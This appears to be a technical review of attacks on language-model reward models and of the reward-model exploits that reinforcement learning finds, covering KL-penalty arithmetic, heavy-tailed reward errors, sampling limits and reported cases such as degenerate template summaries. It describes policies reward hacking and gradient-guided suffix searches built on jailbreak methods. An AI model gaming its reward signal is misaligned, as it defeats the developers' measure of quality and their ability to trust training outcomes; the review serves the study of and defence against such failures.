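# Direct attacks on language reward models and the exploits that reinforcement learning finds

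## Reward models, direct attacks and policy optimization

Developers use reinforcement learning to shape how a language model answers. The model in training, called the policy, writes responses to a set of prompts. A second model, the reward model, scores each response, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score substitutes for something too expensive to collect at that scale, usually a person's judgment of the response or a check that an answer is correct. When the scores derive from people's judgments, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

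Like other neural networks, reward models have weak points that a determined search can find. Researchers have found responses that no reader would accept but that still score above good ones. These include decent answers with stray tokens added at the end, text unrelated to the prompt, and sometimes gibberish. If an attacker finds such a response for a particular reward model, will a policy trained on that same model learn to write it too?

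Writing nonsense would raise the policy's score, but it is less clear whether a training run would ever lead it to do so. The policy usually starts from fluent text, learns only from responses it writes, and is often penalized for drifting from its starting point, the reference policy. A *direct attack* is a search, outside ordinary policy training, for inputs that the reward model overrates, whereas an *RL-discovered exploit* is a kind of overrated response that a policy comes to produce when trained only to raise the score. An exploit is *reachable* for a given training run if that run can both find it by sampling and keep it despite the run's constraints.

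### How reward models learn to score

The commonest kind of reward model begins as an ordinary language model. Developers replace the final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. They then train it on preference pairs: a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ that annotators preferred and a response $y_\ell$ that they rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the first response wins, and training makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, write the loss in its usual form:

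$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(R_\theta(x, y_w) - R_\theta(x, y_\ell)\big)\right]$$

Here $R_\theta$ is the reward model with parameters $\theta$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is about 0.69 when the two responses score the same, 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

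This formula uses only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. It also covers only the responses in the dataset, which are mostly plausible answers. The loss therefore does not directly constrain the score of a random string, which depends on how the network generalizes.

Process reward models score each step of a piece of reasoning instead of the finished response. The step labels they need come either from people, who mark each step right or wrong, or from an automatic estimate, such as the share of continuations from that step that reach the correct answer. The developer must also choose how to combine the step scores into one reward. If the scores are averaged, a policy can raise its reward by padding a solution with safe, trivial steps. Using the lowest step score prevents this, because adding steps can't raise the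 minimum.

A generative judge is a language model that reads the question, the response and often a reference answer, then writes a verdict such as yes or no. The training code converts yes into a reward of 1 and no into 0. Some judges are trained for the task, and others are only prompted. The error that matters is the false positive, where the judge accepts a response it should reject. With a yes-or-no judge, a bad response only has to pass to get the same reward as a correct answer, whereas with a scalar reward model it has to outscore its rivals before training favours it.

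### From scores to policy updates

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, works in rounds. The policy samples a response to each prompt in a batch and the reward model scores it. A further network, the value model, predicts how much reward to expect at each point in the text. The gap between the reward obtained and the reward expected is the advantage, $A_t$, for the token at position $t$. PPO then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest, by maximizing

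$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the sample. The clipping removes any gain from moving that ratio further than $\epsilon$, often 0.2, so each round changes the policy only a little.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, drops the value model. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight responses score 1 and the other, which is overrated, scores 5. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation about 1.32, so the overrated response gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38.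 The update strongly favors the overrated response, regardless of its quality. If all eight had scored 1, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from that prompt.

In both algorithms, a response that the reward model overrates has no effect on training if the policy never samples it. If the policy samples it even occasionally, it can spread quickly, because each update makes it more common in the next batch. Developers usually limit this growth by adding a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy's divergence from the reference policy, weighted by a coefficient $\beta$.

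### Kinds of direct attack

Direct attacks differ in how much access the attacker has to the reward model. An attacker with no access can still apply edits chosen in advance, such as paraphrasing the response, changing its layout or adding an irrelevant sentence. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from edits that leave the meaning or the correct ranking unchanged, and some state-of-the-art reward models fell well below chance accuracy on it.

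An attacker who can query the model for scores can generate many variants of a response and keep the one whose score rises most. Bukharin and colleagues used one such method, TextFooler, which swaps single words for synonyms. An attacker with access to the model's weights can also compute gradients, which show how the score would respond to a small change in each input token. Because tokens are discrete, gradients can only suggest substitutions, which the attacker must then score in full, but they direct the search to the places where the model is most sensitive. Adam Gleave, of the research organization FAR.AI, distinguishes similar levels of access in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023): black box (general knowledge of how the evaluation works), gray box (queries) and white box (weights and source code).

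Attackers also differ in how much of the response they are allowed to change. Some only append tokens and leave the answer intact, so part of the high score may be deserved. Others swap words or insert material in the middle. The least restricted attackers replace the whole response, and the result may be unreadable unless they impose a fluency constraint.

PPO and GRPO don't fit neatly into this scheme. The policy writes the whole response, so it can change any part of it. Like an attacker with score queries, it has access only to the reward model's scores, because the gradients in PPO and GRPO pass through the policy's own probabilities and not through the reward model. But it can query only the responses it samples, while an attacker with gradient access can search directly for strings that the policy would almost never write.

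### High score, low quality

A successful attack needs a high score together with low true quality. Because Bradley-Terry scores only have meaning as differences, Bukharin and colleagues define success on a pair of responses to the same prompt:

$$R(x, y_1) > R(x, y_2) \quad \text{while} \quad R_{\text{gold}}(x, y_1) < R_{\text{gold}}(x, y_2)$$

$R_{\text{gold}}$ stands for the quality that people would find in the response on reflection. Two responses of nearly equal quality can meet this condition by chance, so for their synthetic experiments the researchers also required the response to score above the reference policy's average on the target model and more than 1.96 standard deviations below the policy's average on the gold measure. On 128 test prompts, synonym swaps succeeded 18.8 percent of the time under the looser definition and never under the stricter one.

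No one can observe $R_{\text{gold}}$ directly. In synthetic experiments, a large reward model stands in for it, which makes quality easy to compute, but this model can also be wrong. Bukharin and colleagues used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as their gold model and, in a separate experiment, successfully attacked it. Human annotators could judge quality instead, but they are expensive and can miss small declines. Language models prompted as judges cost less, but attacks may fool them too.

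These measures can disagree widely. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked the Nemotron 70B reward model with responses from a specially trained policy, human annotators counted 83 percent of the attacks as successes, the language model DeepSeek-R1 counted 71 percent and Llama 405B counted only 24 percent. The human figure is based on 50 samples per method and the others on 128 prompts. The scoring rule may explain some of the gap, since a model judge's preference counted only if it stayed the same when the two responses were shown in the opposite order. The gap between humans and DeepSeek-R1 was reversed for synonym swaps against a different reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, where annotators counted about 20 percent as successes and DeepSeek-R1 counted 56 percent. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who or what judged the quality of the responses.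 Mathematics problems with a known final answer are easier to check, though bad reasoning can still lead to a correct answer.

### Whether a policy acts as an adversary

The idea that optimization will find a learned objective's adversarial inputs is older than RLHF for chatbots. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote that in some sense a machine learning system "has an adversarial relationship with its reward function", because any flaw in how designers specified the reward can be exploited to increase it, while the reward function is typically static. They expected learned rewards to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, as neural networks generally are, and noted that in a high-dimensional space, a pathologically high reward along just one dimension may be enough to make the reward function exploitable. They also considered adversarial examples only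 one form of reward hacking, so a reward model hardened against them could still fail in other ways.

A later theorem gives this expectation some support. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. They prove that over the set of all stochastic policies, an imperfect proxy can meet this condition only if one of the two rewards is constant. So there is nearly always some change of policy that raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. However, the theorem covers every possible policy, including ones that no training run would come near.

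Gleave makes the more specific claim that training will find such failures. He separates a system's ability to exploit the model that supervises it from its incentive to do so. For reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, he rates the ability medium and the incentive high, because exploiting the reward model is part of the training objective. He allows that in practice the adversary may be a fairly stupid optimization process. His main evidence comes from Go, where he and his colleagues trained an adversary with less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, a superhuman program. The adversary beat KataGo in 97 percent of games, which shows that optimization can find a hole in a strong network with comparatively little computation. But the result is closer to a direct attack than to RLHF, because the Go adversary started from random play and did not have to play sensibly,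 whereas a language policy starts from fluent prose and may be penalized for departing from it.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gave an early reason to doubt that an agent could reach every adversarial input. It granted that an agent might learn to craft such inputs, but added that the agent "would not necessarily be free to synthesize any possible input to the reward ...", because it would have to produce them through its actions in an environment. That is a real obstacle for a robot or a game player, but a weaker one for a language model, which can in principle emit any string of tokens. In that case, the low probability of most strings protects the reward model.

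Some critics reject the adversarial picture. In the LessWrong discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, one participant objected that there is no malicious ghost hunting for weaknesses in alignment techniques. Another replied that the adversarial selection comes from the system itself or, in some cases, from the training or search procedure that produces it. On this view, selecting for a high score is enough to create adversarial pressure, even without any intention to deceive.

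The fullest exchange took place in the comments under Gleave's post. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that standard online RLHF, in which people keep labelling the policy's fresh outputs, does not need an adversarially robust reward model. When the policy finds a flaw, human raters see the flawed responses, and their labels correct the reward model. On his view, poor robustness just means that the process needs more labels. The reward model only has to be right about what the current policy writes, and only until the next round of feedback. Gleave called this basically right and restated it: if the policy is the final product, the reward model's robustness doesn't matter as long as the feedback steered the policy well.

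Gleave disagreed about how many labels would be needed. If raters must correct most adversarial examples one at a time, the number of labels could grow exponentially, whereas with good generalization it would grow only linearly. He expected hacking to outpace the collection of new labels. He also saw no reason why the adversarial training implicit in RLHF should work better than explicit adversarial training, which had left models vulnerable. Greenblatt expected reward-model hacking to show up early and do little harm beyond lost performance, so developers would have commercial reasons to fix it. Gleave worried that rewarding bad behaviour even for a while might give the policy tendencies that later training would teach it to hide.

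Greenblatt and Gleave disagreed less about the case where nobody collects new labels while the policy trains. Greenblatt thought that case was probably hopeless without very strong regularization, and Gleave named the KL penalty as the main reason RLHF might not need robustness. Gleave also accepted that the reward model has to be robust only in the region around the current policy that the algorithm is likely to explore, but he said, without giving a measurement, that existing reward models fall short of even that. To test this claim, researchers need to find a reward model's weaknesses by attacking it directly, train a policy against the same model, and check which of those weaknesses appear in the policy's outputs.

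## What a policy can reach under a KL penalty and a limited number of samples

An exact formula gives the policy that training under a KL penalty would produce if it could search without limit. This makes it easier to work out whether a policy would keep an exploit than whether it would ever sample one.

### The optimum of the penalized objective

For a prompt $x$, the KL divergence of the policy $\pi$ from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is

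$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the policy always writes a response that had a one-in-a-thousand chance under the reference policy, the divergence is 6.9 nats. For a one-in-a-million response, it is 13.8 nats.

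Training with the penalty maximizes $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model, derives the best policy in a few lines. Since $R$ equals $\beta \log \exp(R/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm, and the objective becomes

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(R(x,y)/\beta)}\right]$$

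The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, gives one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The objective is now $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(R/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

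The same exponential form is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to statistical physics and control theory. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes it as a Bayesian update in which the reference policy is the prior and the reward is the evidence.

Now suppose that all ordinary responses to a prompt score the same, and that a family of exploits with total reference probability $p$ scores $D$ points higher. The family's share of the optimal policy's responses is

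$$\frac{p\, e^{D/\beta}}{1 - p + p\, e^{D/\beta}}$$

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for rewards of 0 and 1, where the favored family is the set of correct answers. Suppose a one-in-a-million family of exploits has an advantage of one point. This is a modest overrating, since under the Bradley-Terry model a one-point lead means that annotators would prefer the response about 73 percent of the time. At $\beta = 0.05$ the exponential factor is $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and exploits make up about 99.8 percent of the optimal policy's responses. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and their share is about 2 percent.

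The change is so abrupt because each nat of rarity offsets a fixed amount of reward, $\beta$. The family takes half of the policy's output when $D$ is roughly $\beta \ln(1/p)$. At 13.8 nats, this threshold is 0.69 points when $\beta$ is 0.05 and 1.38 points when $\beta$ is 0.1, and the one-point advantage lies between the two. A value of $\beta$ copied from one reward model to another may therefore give very different protection if the second model spreads its scores more widely.

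The formula also predicts which exploits the policy will favor. Training multiplies the probabilities of two exploits with the same score by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as under the reference policy. If a gibberish string has a reference probability of $10^{-140}$ and an equally scored readable exploit has one of $10^{-6}$, the string remains $10^{134}$ times less likely after training. To overtake the readable exploit, the string would have to score higher by $\beta$ times the difference in their reference log probabilities, or 15.4 points at $\beta = 0.05$. A policy under a KL penalty should therefore exploit readable errors first, unless the reward model overrates gibberish by much more.

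Real reward models give ordinary responses different scores, so an exploit also has to compete with good, high-scoring responses, which are usually far more common under the reference policy.

### How rare an exploit can be and still appear

The optimum is where training would end with unlimited search, but a real run is limited to the responses it samples. For illustration, a run of 500 updates, with 64 prompts per update and 8 responses per prompt, samples 256,000 responses. A response with a probability of 1 in 256,000 (about 12.5 nats) appears once on average and has a 37 percent chance of never appearing. Much rarer responses will probably not affect training.

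The one-in-a-million exploit family from the last example falls just outside this range. If the policy kept sampling as the reference policy does, it would have about a 23 percent chance of producing even one of these exploits. Roughly three runs in four would therefore never sample one, even at $\beta = 0.05$, where the optimal policy writes almost nothing but exploits.

Larger runs extend the range slowly. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training mathematical reasoning, uses 512 prompts and 16 responses per prompt in each round. At that rate, 500 rounds would draw about 4.1 million responses, 16 times as many as in the example, but would extend the range by only 2.8 nats. The number of responses may also overstate how much the policy explores, because responses that repeat one another reveal few new exploits. In early GRPO runs, the DAPO team found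 that the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell quickly and that responses to some prompts became nearly identical.

The same arithmetic limits what researchers can conclude when they sample a reference policy and find no exploit. Wu and colleagues give the standard result that after $n$ independent samples without a success, the success probability is below about $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence. If 256,000 samples contain no exploit, the probability of one could therefore still be as high as 12 in a million. Even at $\beta = 0.1$, a family of exploits with that probability and a one-point reward advantage would make up about a fifth of the optimal policy's output.

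The table applies both conditions to three invented suffixes. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, so a suffix of $n$ tokens at perplexity $k$ has a probability of $k^{-n}$. The last two columns give the reward advantage a suffix needs to appear in half of the optimal policy's outputs. The value $\beta = 0.001$ comes from a run in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), where a correct answer earned a reward of 1.

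| Suffix (illustrative) | Reference probability | Nats | Expected appearances in 256,000 samples | Advantage needed at β = 0.05 | Advantage needed at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens, perplexity 10 | $10^{-3}$ | 6.9 | 256 | 0.35 | 0.007 |
| 20 tokens, perplexity 10 | $10^{-20}$ | 46.1 | about $10^{-15}$ | 2.3 | 0.05 |
| 20 tokens, perplexity 10 million | $10^{-140}$ | 322.4 | about $10^{-135}$ | 16.1 | 0.32 |

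The policy can easily find the short suffix, and the KL penalty for using it is small. The 20-token suffix at perplexity 10 is just as fluent per token, but the policy has no realistic chance of sampling that exact string. At $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty would also keep the policy from using the unreadable suffix unless it raised the reward by more than 16 points. At $\beta = 0.001$, a gain of a third of a point would offset the penalty, so when the penalty is weak, the policy avoids gibberish mainly because it never samples any.

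### Families of strings and partial rewards

The chance that a policy finds an error in the reward model depends on the total probability of all the responses that trigger it. Any particular long answer is extremely improbable, so looking only at the probability of exact strings underestimates what the policy can reach. If one in a thousand plausible 20-token endings triggers the error, such endings will turn up about 256 times in the illustrative run, although each has a probability of around $10^{-20}$. A habit such as answering with unusual confidence can cover an enormous number of strings, but an attack string found by gradient search may work only in its exact form, in which case only that string's own probability counts.

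If a phrase raises the score wherever it appears, the policy has a chance to produce it at every position in the response. In a response of 1,000 tokens, this can extend the policy's range by as much as 6.9 nats (ln 1,000).

Partial rewards help even more. Suppose that each token of a 20-token suffix at perplexity 10 raises the score a little. The policy writes the first token about one time in ten, receives a higher reward and learns to write it more often. Once the first token is common, the policy finds the second in the same way. The search then takes about 200 samples, plus those needed for the updates to make each token common, instead of $10^{20}$ complete attempts. If only the finished suffix earns a reward, the policy can't learn it one token at a time. At perplexity 10 million, partial rewards are of little use even if every token raises the score, because the first token would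 turn up about once in 39 such runs.

An exploit can also spread from prompts where it is common to prompts where it is rare, because training on any prompt updates the same network. Counting samples for a single prompt doesn't account for this spread.

A policy can change most of a response while incurring only a small KL penalty, because the penalty is summed over tokens and a few unlikely tokens can change which text is likely to follow. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) trained a language model to play a teacher in a chat, under a total KL budget of 10 or 20. The trained policy often switched to sending empty messages. This added little divergence because the reference model also tended to keep sending them once the pattern had started. In a longer chat with the same total budget, empty messages were about as frequent as before at a budget of 10 and more frequent at 20.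 The paper advises developers to monitor total divergence rather than divergence per token, which looks reassuringly small in a long conversation.

### When the penalty fails: heavy-tailed errors

The examples so far have fixed the exploit's advantage at a point or two. The results change if a reward model occasionally gives enormous scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward model's score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the response's true utility and $X$ is the error. They ask when a KL penalty is enough to ensure that optimizing $U$ improves $V$.

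What a policy can reach depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if $\Pr(X > x)$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential, meaning that $e^{sx} \Pr(X > x)$ goes to infinity for every $s > 0$. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

For a heavy-tailed score, Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy obtains an average reward as high as one likes while its KL divergence from the reference policy is as close to zero as one likes. The proof builds the policy directly. Pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of responses that score above it to $c/t$. Each of them scores at least $t$, so the average reward rises by about $c$ or more. The divergence is roughly

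$$\frac{c}{t} \ln \frac{c/t}{\Pr(U > t)}$$

Suppose the chance of exceeding $t$ is $t^{-3}$, with $c = 10$ and $t = 10{,}000$. The policy then writes an extreme response one time in 1,000 and gains at least about 10 points on average, with a divergence of only 0.02 nats. Raising the threshold reduces the divergence needed for the same gain. With an exponential tail, where the chance is $e^{-t}$, the gain would require about 10 nats, and raising the threshold would not reduce that.

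Such a policy behaves like the reference policy 999 times in 1,000, so its true utility is hardly better. The researchers call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They obtain a similar result for a system that selects responses above a very high score, under somewhat stronger conditions on the tails. The problem therefore does not come from the KL penalty alone.

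If error and utility are instead both light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true utility grows without bound as $\beta$ goes to zero. This can fail without independence, even if every tail is light. The researchers give a counterexample in which errors occur only in mediocre responses but average out to zero at every level of quality, so selecting for extreme scores yields mediocre responses with large errors. They accept that real reward models seem to violate independence, and suggest that this is why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization in OpenAI's experiments.

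The heavy-tailed theorem shows that certain policies exist, but training might not find them. In the power-law example, the reference policy writes a response scoring above 10,000 with a probability of $10^{-12}$, so any run considered here is very unlikely to sample one. Heavy tails still raise the best score in a large sample, and the best of 256,000 samples would score around 63 under the power law, compared with around 12.5 under the exponential. Kwa and colleagues add that the outcome depends on training dynamics, and they think it more likely that reward and divergence both keep growing than that the divergence falls to zero.

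To see which case applies in practice, they tested a small OpenAssistant reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's text looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

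Random sampling reveals little about extreme scores, so the researchers also attacked Starling directly. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster version of a method for finding suffixes that make chatbots ignore their safety training, to optimize Starling's score. They ran this gradient-guided search for 1,000 iterations on sequences of 133 tokens.

The best sequence would gain a policy little reward for the KL divergence it required. Its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340 nats, or −10 nats per token. A policy that used it 1 percent of the time and otherwise copied Llama would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 points of average reward. A policy that wrote only the top one in about 630,000 of Llama's ordinary responses, ranked by reward, would diverge by the same amount and gain far more. By the share formula, the sequence's reward advantage of about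 2.6 points would offset its low probability only if $\beta$ were below roughly 0.002. At ordinary values of $\beta$, the KL penalty would far outweigh the added reward. This is one of the few cases where researchers have measured that tradeoff for a string from a direct attack.

It is less clear how far this result extends. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a stronger method might have found much higher scores. A light-tailed score makes light-tailed error likely but doesn't prove it. Most importantly, the tail depends on both the reward model and the reference policy, so results from these two models, the larger of which has 7 billion parameters, don't establish how models with other data, architectures and score ranges behave.

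*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) tests a KL penalty under an attack that searches raw token sequences. The scores had heavier tails than a normal distribution, and the gold reward rose and then collapsed despite the penalty. With a penalty based on Rényi divergence, the gold reward usually rose and then leveled off.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so an extreme ratio that occurs one time in 1,000 adds little to it. Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm of the average ratio, which a single extreme ratio can dominate. In the power-law example above, the KL divergence is 0.02 nats and the Rényi divergence is 13.8. The experiment shows that exploitation can itself produce heavy tails, but it used a deliberate token-level attack, so it does not show whether an ordinary policy would ever sample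 from that region.

### Whether trained policies leave the base model's range

If training mostly amplifies what the reference policy already writes, sampling the reference policy should reveal most of the exploits training will find. The best evidence on this comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on reasoning problems, where the reward is a check on the final answer. Researchers measure a model's range with pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

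Yue and colleagues compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

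A lucky guess can also produce a right answer, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the hardest solved problems. In the school mathematics set GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The researchers also measured the perplexity of the trained model's responses under the base model. It matched the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, so training had moved the policy toward text to which the base model already assigned high probability. This check used only two competition problems with 16 responses each, which is weak evidence for the claim that all the trained model's reasoning paths were already present in the base model.

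*ProRL* (2025) makes the opposing case, claiming in its title that prolonged reinforcement learning expands reasoning boundaries. Its method combines long training on varied tasks with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference policy. Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on *ProRL*, tested its models question by question. Out of about 3,400 questions, with up to 8,192 attempts at each, the second ProRL model solved 48 that its base model never solved, but no longer solved 175 that the base model had. All the trained models they compared lost more questions than they gained.

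Averages hide some large changes, however. On one set of graph-coloring puzzles, the base model solved almost nothing in its first few attempts and 90 percent with 4,096 attempts. ProRL solved 88 percent on the first try. Solutions that the base model found perhaps once in one or two thousand attempts became routine after training. Easier puzzles of the same type, which the base model solved 14 percent of the time on the first try, may have helped ProRL learn the harder ones. Training also produced some behavior that heavy sampling of the base model doesn't find. On another task, boxnet, ProRL was still ahead at 16,384 attempts, by 49 to 35 percent.

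Resetting the reference policy also in effect weakens the penalty, whatever the configured value of $\beta$, because the penalty then measures departures from a policy that has already moved. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, two stages at $\beta = 0.1$ multiply every probability by $\exp(R/0.1)$ twice, which has the same effect as one stage at $\beta = 0.05$. In the earlier illustration, the exploit family would go from 2 percent after the first stage to 99.8 percent after the second.

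Other results support the view that sampling is the main constraint. Wu and colleagues started from one base model and one dataset, and found that supervised training on worked solutions kept or widened the range on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning narrowed it on four. The network could evidently learn the extra solutions when given them. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves that, in a setting where the learner can only sample from the language model, poor coverage by the base model sets a lower bound on the running time of any algorithm. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) gives a practical version of this, that training is not expected to solve problems on which the reference policy fails all 50 of 50 attempts. The graph-coloring result shows that this rule of thumb is too strict when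 the training set includes related, easier problems.

These results should carry over in part to exploits, because the update depends only on the score and so amplifies a wrong response that passes just as it would a right one. But a scalar reward model gives partial credit, unlike a yes-or-no check on the final answer, so a policy can raise its reward in small steps. These studies therefore probably understate how far a policy can move when a reward model does the scoring. They also measured correct answers, and nobody has run the equivalent count for reward-model errors across thousands of prompts.

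Drawing many samples exposes a checker's mistakes. Wu and colleagues warn that at large sampling budgets, even rare false acceptances can affect their counts. For example, if a checker wrongly accepts one response in 10,000 and a model gets 8,192 attempts at each problem, the checker would credit the model with 56 percent of the problems it cannot solve. At the same error rate, a training run of a few hundred thousand samples would reward dozens of wrong responses.

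### Training without the penalty

The KL penalty is no longer standard in reasoning work. *DAPO* dropped it in March 2025, on the grounds that a policy learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. It also replaced the learned reward model with a rule that gave 1 if the final answer matched a known integer and −1 otherwise, because reward models usually suffer from reward hacking. The two decisions make sense together, since a policy has much less to exploit in a comparison of integers than in a neural network's score.

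Other papers have also dropped the KL penalty. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, removes it, citing *DAPO*. Yue and colleagues left it out of their main comparison of six algorithms. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses the DAPO objective in all of its reinforcement learning stages, where running tests on code determines success. However, ProRL kept a penalty, and *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) replaces it with other divergence terms to stop the policy's answers from becoming too uniform. These examples don't show how many developers train without a penalty, and the recipes behind most commercial models are not public.

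With a learned reward model, the penalty still seems to matter. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained policies on an ordinary reward model with and without KL regularization. The regularized policy performed much better, because the unregularized one exploited the reward model. When the researchers retrained the reward model to give lower scores to responses it might overrate, the unregularized policy did better. The need for a penalty depends on the reward, so a training recipe that is safe with an exact answer check may not be safe with a generative judge.

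Early stopping may also work about as well as an explicit KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty lets a policy collect more proxy reward than early stopping at the same divergence, but about the same true reward. In Yue and colleagues' single run with $\beta = 0.001$, the penalty did not preserve the range of solutions. Pass@1 was similar to the run without it, but pass@128 was much lower.

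A policy without a KL penalty still has other fluency constraints. It starts from fluent text and learns only from its own samples, so the sampling limit applies in full. Clipping also slows the rise of rare tokens. With the usual $\epsilon$ of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to about 0.012 in one round before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. *DAPO* increases the upper limit to 0.28 so that unlikely tokens can rise faster. A token that starts at 0.001 and reaches the limit in every round would need about 34 rounds to reach 0.5 with a limit of 0.2, and about 25 with 0.28. The 2026 code-generation recipe presents the higher limit as a way to reinforce rare successes strongly, but it speeds up a rare exploit just as much.

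Another DAPO feature has a similar effect, discarding prompts on which every response passes or every response fails. When the policy can't honestly solve a prompt, a single wrongly accepted response keeps the whole group in training, and the update then reinforces that response.

Policy gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO also tend to stay near the starting model even without an explicit KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that, under suitable conditions, they converge to the optimal policy with the smallest KL divergence from that model. When many responses earn the top reward, as with a correct-or-incorrect check, this favors responses that were already likely at the start. The protection is weaker with a scalar reward model, because the result only concerns the choice among policies that earn equal reward. It doesn't favor an ordinary response over a strange one that scores higher.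 If a string of gibberish has the highest score, the policy will avoid it only if it is too hard to find during training.

That difficulty can shrink during training. The DAPO team noticed that overlong responses in their runs often contained gibberish and repeated words, so the policy was already sampling gibberish that the answer check had not rewarded. They also noticed that the standard GRPO loss penalized these patterns too weakly, so entropy and length kept growing. They changed the loss to weight every token equally and added a penalty for excessive length.

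## What ordinary RLHF runs have exploited

In published RLHF runs, policies were trained only to score higher, and nobody was searching for the reward model's weak points. Most of the exploits that emerged are readable, and several began as habits the starting model already had.

### Degenerate summaries at high divergence

The best-known early example is from OpenAI. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of summaries. To find out how hard they could optimize, the researchers trained several policies against an early version of the reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with the original posters' own. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with heavier optimization their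 quality fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their scores rose.

The most heavily optimized policy, at a KL of 250, wrote summaries that followed a template. The published examples describe someone behaving badly (usually "stubbornly"), then continue with three question marks and the words "negatively effecting". Most end with a crude demand for change and a misspelled plea for help. The researchers noted that the summaries still gave the rough gist of each post.

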